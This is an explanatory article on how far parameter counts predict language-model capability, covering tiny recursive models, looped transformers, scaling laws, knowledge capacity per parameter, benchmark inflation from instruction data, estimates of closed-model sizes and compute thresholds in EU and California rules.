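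In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize trained HRM only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out the 560 other puzzles in its usual training set. HRM still solved 31%, compared with 41% normally. Most of its score therefore came from learning the test puzzles' own rules rather than from general skill learned on other puzzles.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a published copy of TRM and found that it depends completely on the vector assigned to each puzzle. It solved 40% of the puzzles when given the correct vectors and none when given random or blank ones.

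The puzzle vectors also make "7 million parameters" misleading, because that count leaves them out. For ARC-AGI, TRM learns a separate vector of 512 numbers for each altered copy of each puzzle. There are 960 puzzles and about 1,000 copies of each, so the vectors contain roughly 490 million learned numbers, about 70 times as many as the rest of the model. The network uses only one of these vectors at a time, much as a language model looks up one row of its vocabulary table for each token.

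The altered copies also matter at test time. TRM solves about 1,000 rotated, reflected, shifted or recolored versions of each puzzle and submits the most common answers. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that its score fell from 40% to 29.25% when it made a single attempt at the original version. Far fewer copies would probably be enough for training. In ARC Prize's tests, HRM did nearly as well with 300 copies as with 1,000, and with 30 it came within 4% of its best score.

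Running the network repeatedly takes a lot of computation. For a 30 by 30 grid, 336 runs take about 3.8 trillion operations, not counting comparisons between cells. Solving 1,000 versions takes as many operations as GPT-3 needs to process about 11,000 tokens.

On ARC-AGI, much of TRM's effective depth seems to go unused after training. Roye-Azar and colleagues recorded TRM's answer after each round of recursion. The model scored 38.25% after the first round and 40.50% after the last, and running more rounds than were used in training did not help.

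The HRM experiments suggest that repetition is more important during training than during testing. Letting HRM refine its answers up to eight times instead of once doubled its score. A model that trained with up to 16 repetitions but used only one in the test scored over 15 points higher than a model that used only one in both training and testing. ARC Prize also replaced HRM with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training method. The transformer scored within about five points of HRM, so the brain-inspired structure contributed little.

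### Later versions

The best results for very small networks have improved since 2025, though much more on Sudoku than on ARC-AGI-2. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the answer and the notes into one set of vectors. Some entries change quickly and others slowly, and the model reads its answer from the slow ones. This version has the same number of parameters as TRM and scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Glass and colleagues also cite the Universal Reasoning Model, a looped model with four layers and twice as much training, which scored 53.8% and 16.0%.

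They found that TRM can get worse if it trains for too long. In their Sudoku runs, its average accuracy peaked at 88.3% and fell to 77.3% by the end, while accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. The new version ended at 91.2%. They also found a mistake in TRM's training data for mazes. Rotating a maze together with its solution can produce a path that is as short as the expected one but doesn't match it. After they corrected this, TRM solved 94.5% of the mazes, up from the published 85.3%.

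On Sudoku, extra effective depth helps after training. The new version was trained with 16 repetitions per puzzle, and using 64 at test time raised its accuracy from 91.2% to 96.7% without changing its weights.

Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, offer an alternative to longer runs. They noticed that TRM often settles on a wrong answer and stays there however long it continues. Their method runs the model 100 times in parallel, with small random changes to its notes, and picks the answer that the model itself rates most likely to be correct. They compared this with more depth on a mix of pencil puzzles:

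| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One run, 16 repetitions | 62.6% |
| One run, 1,600 repetitions | 69.4% |
| 100 runs, 16 repetitions each | 89.8% |
| 100 runs, 48 repetitions each | 91.2% |

The second and third rows represent the same amount of computation, which the parallel runs used much more effectively. On hard Sudoku puzzles, the method raised accuracy from 87.3% to 98.75%. On ARC-AGI-2, it raised the score for a single attempt from 7.4% to 8.5% but left the usual two-attempt score unchanged. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the model is worse at judging its own answers on ARC-AGI-2.

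They also compared the method with seven large language models from late 2025 and early 2026, which together solved 55.1% of the pencil puzzles. The small network had trained on these puzzle types, and the test contained only 49 puzzles. The result shows how well a specialized network with 7 million parameters can do, but provides little evidence of how such a network would compare with the large models of late 2026.

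### Layer reuse in language models

Liu and colleagues tried reusing layers in MobileLLM because a phone has little memory for weights. In their preferred design, each block runs twice in a row, so 30 stored layers have an effective depth of 60. A phone's fastest memory can hold about one block, so running that block again before loading the next adds little delay.

With this change, average accuracy on eight common-sense tests rose from 46.3% to 47.0% for the model with 125 million parameters and from 51.3% to 52.1% for the one with 345 million. In shorter trials, running the whole stack twice worked slightly better, but the phone would have to load every block a second time. Chance could explain some of these small gains, though repetition helped at both sizes and in all three arrangements that Liu and colleagues tried.

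Ouyang and colleagues compared looped language models with the ordinary transformers described earlier. In their looped models, the first and last few layers run once and the middle layers run two or four times. The models in each row of the table below have the same effective depth and trained on the same number of tokens. The last column gives the loss of the best ordinary model of the same size, which had 24 layers.

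| Size of ordinary model | Effective depth | Layers stored when looped | Ordinary | Plain loop | Loopback | Best ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 191 million | 20 | 8 | 2.624 | 2.680 | 2.619 | Not tested |
| 374 million | 32 | 18 | 2.440 | 2.437 | 2.401 | 2.420 |
| 778 million | 48 | 27 | 2.264 | 2.274 | 2.240 | 2.244 |

In the first row, the plain loop has 40% as many weights in its blocks as the ordinary model. By Kaplan's formula, an ordinary model that small should have a loss about 7% higher, but the plain loop's loss is only 2% higher. In the other two rows, it has 56% of the block weights and almost the same loss as an ordinary model of equal depth.

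Loopback, which Ouyang and colleagues propose, does better still. In a plain loop, the same blocks add similar updates to the vector on every pass, and these can build up. Loopback gives updates from earlier passes less weight and uses a small attention step to adjust the balance. Most of the improvement comes from the reduced weight. Removing it raised the loss by 0.043 nats at the smallest size, while removing the attention step raised it by only 0.003.

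The ordinary models with 32 and 48 layers are a weak comparison because both are deeper than is best for their size. Compared with the 24-layer models, Loopback's advantage shrinks from 0.039 to 0.019 nats at 374 million parameters and from 0.024 to 0.004 at 778 million. The 0.004 difference is too small to be meaningful. Still, Loopback matches the best ordinary model with little more than half its block weights. Loopback also had a lower loss than ordinary models of equal depth at 1.4 billion and 3 billion parameters, with 68% and 75% of their block weights.

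Looping reduces the number of stored weights but not the computation. A looped model also has to store separate keys and values for each pass, since each pass produces different ones.

These models also give some evidence on whether using context depends on depth. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, usually from details several sentences back. With 56% of the block weights, plain loops scored 31.7% and 37.8%, compared with 30.3% and 37.8% for ordinary models of equal depth. With 40% of the weights, the plain loop scored 22.0%, compared with 24.5% for the ordinary model. Using context therefore seems to depend more on effective depth than on the number of weights, at least until the loop has to reuse its weights heavily. The models were too small to test Eldan and Li's claim about facts. They scored between 23% and 27% on MMLU, about as well as random guessing.

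Unlike the Sudoku solvers, looped language models don't usually improve when they run for more passes than they did in training. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the passes in their smallest models from four to eight, loss rose by 0.454 nats for the plain loop and by 0.060 for Loopback. At 3 billion parameters, one extra pass raised Loopback's average score on 13 benchmarks from 49.45% to 50.17%, but this gain is small and comes from a single model.

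## What parameter count says about capability

Among language models trained in the same way, those with more parameters predict text better and remember more facts. Parameter count is a much weaker guide to capability when training differs. Two models of identical shape have scored 14 points apart on the same tests, and new models can match older ones ten times their size. The developers of the strongest models in 2026 don't publish parameter counts.

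### Size, data and loss

The law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, with loss proportional to N^(−0.076), applies to models with plenty of training data. By this law, ten times as many parameters lower the loss by 16%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many. A second law, with an exponent of 0.095, describes how a large model's loss falls as the number of training tokens, D, increases. A single formula combines the two:

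loss = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095

When D is small, the second term dominates and a larger model helps very little.

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a developer with ten times the computation train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Researchers at DeepMind revised this advice in 2022. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computation calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. Their results favoured roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

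DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. Estimated at six operations per parameter per token, the two took similar amounts of computation, 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher. Chinchilla did better on most tests, and scored 67.5% on MMLU compared with Gopher's 60%.

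The combined formula from 2020 wrongly predicts a lower loss for Gopher (1.71) than for Chinchilla (1.74). Both models lie far outside the range of the original experiments, which stopped at 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens of text. In 2024, Pearce and Song traced much of the disagreement between the two groups to the vocabulary tables, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their parameter count. Leaving them out distorts the trend among small models.

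Newer formulas for loss, such as Liu and Gore's, include a constant that adding parameters can't reduce, so they predict smaller gains from enlarging a model that is already large. Kaplan's law implies that doubling GPT-3's parameters would lower its loss by about 0.08 nats, while Liu and Gore's fit implies a drop of only about 0.01 nats. A small change in loss can still matter for particular tasks, but a developer who doubles a large model's size shouldn't expect average loss to fall much.

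### How much a parameter can store

Two research groups have tried to measure how many bits of information a model can store per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, summarizes their results as a range of about 2 to 4 bits. (This is Bojie Li, who did not work on Index-1.9B.)

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birthplace, employer and other details at random, so they knew how much information the text contained. For example, an employer chosen from 256 equally likely companies amounts to 8 bits, because 2⁸ = 256. The models could store about 2 bits of such facts per parameter if each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times.

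Morris and colleagues got a higher figure in 2025, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A model can predict such a string better than chance only by memorizing it, so the improvement in its predictions shows how many bits it has stored. As the researchers added more strings, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at a value proportional to the model's size. With ordinary text, models memorized passages until they ran out of capacity and then relied more on general patterns.

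The two figures differ at least partly because the experiments measured different things. Morris and colleagues counted every bit that helped a model reproduce an exact string. Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts, which a model must attach to the right person and recognize in varied wording. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many questions a model can answer from memory.

At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could store about 810 billion bits of facts, or 101 gigabytes, which is an eighth of the size of its weights in a 16-bit format. Li estimates that the founding year of an institution contains about 9 bits of information if it could be any year from 1500 to 2025. A model with a billion parameters could therefore hold at most about 220 million such dates. It would hold fewer in practice because it also needs weights for grammar and reasoning, and most obscure facts appear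 only a few times in its training data. Lu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that memorizing everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

### Rare facts in released models

Li tested whether this relationship shows up in models that companies have released. The test has 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of difficulty, and it excludes questions that a model could answer by reasoning. The easiest questions are about well-known facts, such as the capital of Portugal, and some of the hardest are about the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Li gave the test to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters.

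The share of correct answers rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91), a much closer relationship than on most benchmarks, and the pattern held across 19 developers with different data and training methods. Li's figures imply that doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 percentage points.

For mixtures of experts, the total parameter count was a better predictor of scores than the active count, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41. This makes sense if a model can store a rare fact in an expert that it seldom uses.

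### Two versions of Index-1.9B

Reasoning and exam scores depend much more on training. The clearest example is Index-1.9B, which Li and colleagues at the Chinese video company Bilibili released in two versions. Both have the same shape and size and were trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. For the final 400 billion tokens, the standard version's training data included some instruction data (questions or requests paired with good answers). The control version, Index-1.9B-Pure, was trained only on natural text.

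The researchers also ran a smaller experiment to isolate the effect. They took one partly trained model and continued its training in two separate runs of 50,000 steps each. The only difference was that 7% of the data in one run was instruction data. The last column below shows how much that run gained over the other.

| Test | Control | Standard | Difference | Difference in the smaller experiment |
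|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams in English) | 46.2 | 52.5 | +6.3 | +7.5 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 46.5 | 57.0 | +10.5 | +8.8 |
| CMMLU (exams in Chinese) | 45.2 | 52.8 | +7.6 | +7.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 62.6 | 80.7 | +18.1 | −5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.0 | 65.2 | +23.2 | +16.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 61.1 | 81.4 | +20.3 | +17.3 |
| Average of these six | 50.61 | 64.92 | +14.3 | +8.7 |
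| GSM8K (math word problems) | 12.6 | 28.2 | +15.6 | +16.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.2 | 18.9 | +6.7 | +6.1 |

The control and the standard version both have 1.9 billion parameters. On the six-test average, the control scores about the same as Llama-2-7B (50.79), and the standard version beats Llama-2-13B (57.51). Two of the six tests are in Chinese, which puts the Llama models at a disadvantage. On the four English tests, the control scores 53.0, below Llama-2-7B at 60.3, and the standard version scores 69.9, above Llama-2-13B at 66.6.

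### Ability or familiarity with the test

Li and colleagues say that instruction data inflates benchmark scores, and the pattern of gains gives this some support. In the smaller experiment, two of the largest gains were on school science questions with short multiple-choice answers, a format that instruction data often contains. The gains on MMLU, which covers far more subjects, were less than half as large.

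But familiarity with multiple-choice questions can't explain the gains on GSM8K or HumanEval, where the model has to write out a calculation or a program. The model may have learned to solve such problems, or its instruction data may have contained very similar ones. Li and colleagues mention an earlier report that some developers seem to have trained on GSM8K questions without saying so.

The standard version scored 18 points higher than the control on HellaSwag, yet instruction data lowered the HellaSwag score in the smaller experiment. HellaSwag contributes 3 of the 14.3 points in the average gap, and something other than the presence of instruction data probably caused those 3 points. The 8.7-point gap in the smaller experiment is a better estimate of the effect of instruction data.

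Nobody has reported how much of the gap would remain if both versions got the same practice before the tests. If a short round of practice closed the gap, most of the difference would be due to familiarity. If the control stayed behind, the instruction data must have taught the standard version something more lasting.

Scores can also jump during training while the parameter count and the mix of data stay the same. After a trillion tokens, Index-1.9B scored about 26% on MMLU, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. By 1.2 trillion tokens it had reached about 33%, a jump for which Li and colleagues have no firm explanation.

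### Differences between models of about 7 billion parameters

The spread is even wider between models from different developers. Li and colleagues list MMLU scores for several 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters, taking some of the scores from the developers' own reports. Falcon-7B scored 26.2%, Llama-2-7B 44.3% and Mistral-7B 60.1%. Falcon-40B, with about six times as many parameters as Mistral-7B, scored 55.4%.

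The gap between models also depends on the test. On HellaSwag, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B were only 5 points apart, at 76.3% and 81.3%. It seems that all these models learned to predict how an everyday scene continues, but not all of them learned to answer exam questions.

Some of the differences may come from the scoring. In the same list, Baichuan2-7B gets 25.0% on HellaSwag, the score expected from guessing, while the 13-billion-parameter version gets 72.6%. The smaller model scores well on other tests, so the testing software probably misread its answers. Errors like this can go unnoticed in a ranking of models by size and score.

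### What else predicts benchmark scores

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, looked for the causes of such differences across 92 open models, released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. The researchers left out mixtures of experts and models with extra training after the main stage, so the differences they studied came from the original design and data.

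They recorded each model's size, number of training tokens, design details and mix of training text. Many developers don't fully describe their training text, so the researchers also estimated the mix by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages without a prompt and sorting these by type. A model trained on many web pages tends to write text that resembles them. Where the researchers knew the true share of web text, their estimates matched it closely, with a correlation of 0.92.

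They then trained a program to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Adding the other information to size and number of tokens improved the predictions on every benchmark, by a relative 3% to 28%. Models with about 15–25% code in their data had the best balance between language and programming tasks. Models with more web text tended to do worse on a test of truthfulness.

An improvement of 3% means that size and data already accounted for nearly everything the program could predict about that benchmark, while an improvement of 28% means that the other choices clearly mattered. The effect of size also varied by benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer wrongly, scores fell and then rose as models grew.

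These results are correlations. A developer who uses the right share of code may also clean its data more carefully, and the program can't fully separate the two. The Index-1.9B experiment is stronger evidence about cause, although it covers only one change to one model.

### How fast smaller models catch up

Better training methods gradually reduce the size a model needs for a given score. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They define a model's capability density as

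density = effective parameter count / actual parameter count

where the effective parameter count is the size at which a standard reference model would get the same score. A model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

They estimated the effective count as follows:

1. They trained six sizes of reference model, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter.
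2. They fitted a formula that predicts a reference model's loss on the correct answers to test questions from its size and amount of training data.
3. They used well-trained open models to fit an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into a test score.
4. For each model they wanted to rate, they worked backward from its score to a loss, and from the loss to the size of a reference model trained on a trillion tokens.

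Among 29 open models, the highest density at any date doubled about every 3.3 months, measured on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports that the published version of the study covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

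Xiao and colleagues rate MiniCPM-2.4B, released in February 2024, as equal to or better than Mistral-7B, released four months earlier. In Li and colleagues' results, a fine-tuned version of MiniCPM had nearly the same average as Mistral on four English tests (68.8 compared with 69.2), but the scores on individual tests differed widely. MiniCPM was 6 points behind on MMLU and 14 behind on HellaSwag, and made up for this mainly with a 14-point lead on ARC-Challenge, one of the tests on which instruction data produced a large gain for Index-1.9B.

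There are other reasons to treat the doubling time with caution. The largest reference model has only 828 million parameters, so the method has to extrapolate a long way to rate models with tens of billions. Some of the researchers also developed the MiniCPM models that they rate highly. Above all, the method treats any rise in a benchmark score as a rise in capability, and developers have become much better at preparing models for benchmarks.

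In a slower example from Li, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, which means the required parameter count halved roughly every 11 months. At the densing law's rate, a tenfold reduction takes less than a year, so a model with only 56 million parameters should be enough after three years. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could store 14 megabytes of facts, which seems far too little for MMLU's 57 subjects. Li's example gives only a minimum rate of progress, because an even smaller 2026 model may match the older one. Still, the densing law's rate can't have held for long on tests that require knowledge.

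### Facts take up as much room as before

Li found no clear sign that newer models store more rare facts for their size. Among 100 open models with known release dates, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which could be due to chance. If the densing law applied to rare facts, scores would have risen by about 1.3 points a month.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the analysis for a forum post, tried several variations, and got the same result each time. But they disagree with Li's claim to have falsified the densing law. They think the law was never meant to cover memory for rare facts, and that models of a given size have improved at tasks such as programming.

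Li's explanation is that a skill such as arithmetic follows rules, which a better-trained model can store more compactly. A founding date follows no rule, so the model has to store it separately. If that is right, the value of extra parameters depends on the task. A small model that can search for information may lose little by storing few facts, while one that must answer from memory will keep falling behind larger models.

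### Comparing different designs

The same parameter count can also refer to different amounts of storage and computation. For example, DeepSeek-V3 can store more facts than Llama 3.1 405B, but Llama does about eleven times as much computation per token, so which model is larger depends on the purpose of the comparison.

The precision of the weights can also affect how much a model stores. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could still store about 2 bits of facts per parameter after being reduced to 8 bits per weight. Much lower precision must eventually reduce capacity. In some experimental models, each weight can only be −1, 0 or 1. Such a weight holds at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so a billion of them can't store the 2 billion bits of facts that a billion ordinary parameters can.

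Many small models are distilled, meaning they learn partly from the outputs of larger ones. A distilled model's score reflects the larger model's training as well as its own size, so it doesn't show what the same number of parameters could achieve from ordinary text. Distillation doesn't necessarily use the weights more efficiently than ordinary training does. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with their originals and found that distillation and pruning, which removes weights from a trained model, usually lowered the density because they reduced effective size by a larger share than actual size.

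Finally, a model can do better without new weights if it writes out more reasoning before it answers, much as the Tiny Recursive Model benefits from repeated passes. The effect appears even on Li's factual questions. The original version of that study estimated the size of Grok-4.20 from its score, and got 110 billion parameters when the model answered directly and 540 billion when it reasoned first. At least one estimate must be wrong, and the gap shows that the effect of extra computation can easily be mistaken for that of more parameters.

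### Undisclosed sizes

Developers of downloadable models usually publish parameter counts, which anyone with the files can check. Benjamin and Lawrence list Kimi K2.5 at 1 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish counts for their closed models.

Outsiders often estimate a closed model's size from its price and speed. Li notes that these estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because price and speed also depend on the hardware and on how the company runs the model. Li instead uses the closed model's score on the factual test, which should indicate its approximate size if scores rise steadily with size among open models.

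The first version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread widely online. Benjamin and Lawrence found two main problems:

- Li's scoring took off points for wrong answers, which should have given many small models negative scores on the harder levels. The code replaced these negative scores with zero, although the paper stated that it didn't. Small models therefore looked better than they should have, and the line relating score to size was too flat.
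- About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, some asked about a researcher whose name belonged to several people.

The flat line had a large effect because the method estimates size from score. With the original scoring, each 0.1 increase in score, on a scale with a maximum of 1, multiplied the estimated parameter count by 4.8. Without the zeros, the factor was 2.3. After correcting both problems, Benjamin and Lawrence estimated 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, but they don't regard these estimates as reliable either. The method can't reliably determine a model's size, since it gives 9.7 trillion or 1.5 trillion depending on how it treats wrong answers.

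Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions. The current version reports ranges of about a factor of three in either direction and suggests that several closed models may be larger than any open one. These ranges depend on the assumption that closed models store facts about as efficiently as open ones, which nobody outside the companies can check. A model that refuses to answer questions about obscure people would also look smaller than it is.

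### Loss and computation as alternatives

In late 2026, two of these companies published other measurements of their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare models by their loss and use it to set shared safety standards. The article gives losses for 13 OpenAI models, measured on text from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The losses alone don't show whether the newer models are larger or better trained.

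Jared Kaplan, who helped lead the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. Loss measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for good results. This changes the values of the weights without adding any.

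The second stage can make a large difference. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on a combined capability score. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Scaling laws such as Kaplan's describe how size affects the loss, so they can't predict how much ability the second stage adds.

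Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, another leader of the 2020 study, as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated this figure and that much recent progress came from better algorithms. The total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to that forum post points out that the very strongest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

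This limit on computation is a poor guide to the number of parameters. If a developer used all 10²⁶ operations for pretraining at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 910 billion active parameters. At 200 tokens per parameter, it would have about 290 billion. A mixture of experts could have many times more parameters in total, and a model could be smaller if much of the computation went to reinforcement learning.

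### Parameter counts in regulation

European Union rules have also moved from parameters to computation. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, suggests that a model counts as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that use a different marker, more than 10²³ training operations, for models that can generate language, images or video. The Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

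A model can meet one of the two markers for general-purpose models and not the other. A model with exactly a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations only if it trains on about 17 trillion tokens. The table below applies the markers to models whose training data is known, counting six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Training operations | Over a billion parameters | Over 10²³ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
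|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index-1.9B | 2.2 billion | 3.2 × 10²² | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Solar Open | 102.6 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Training computation accounts for training data as well as model size, and it treats mixtures of experts more consistently than parameter count does. But it also becomes outdated as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times as many operations to train as GPT-3, but it is much more capable than that difference alone would suggest.

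Anthropic's disclosure raises the same problem for California, whose law SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it. McCandlish said Anthropic had supported this threshold as a starting point and since June 2026 had recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. McCandlish also argued that rules should consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.
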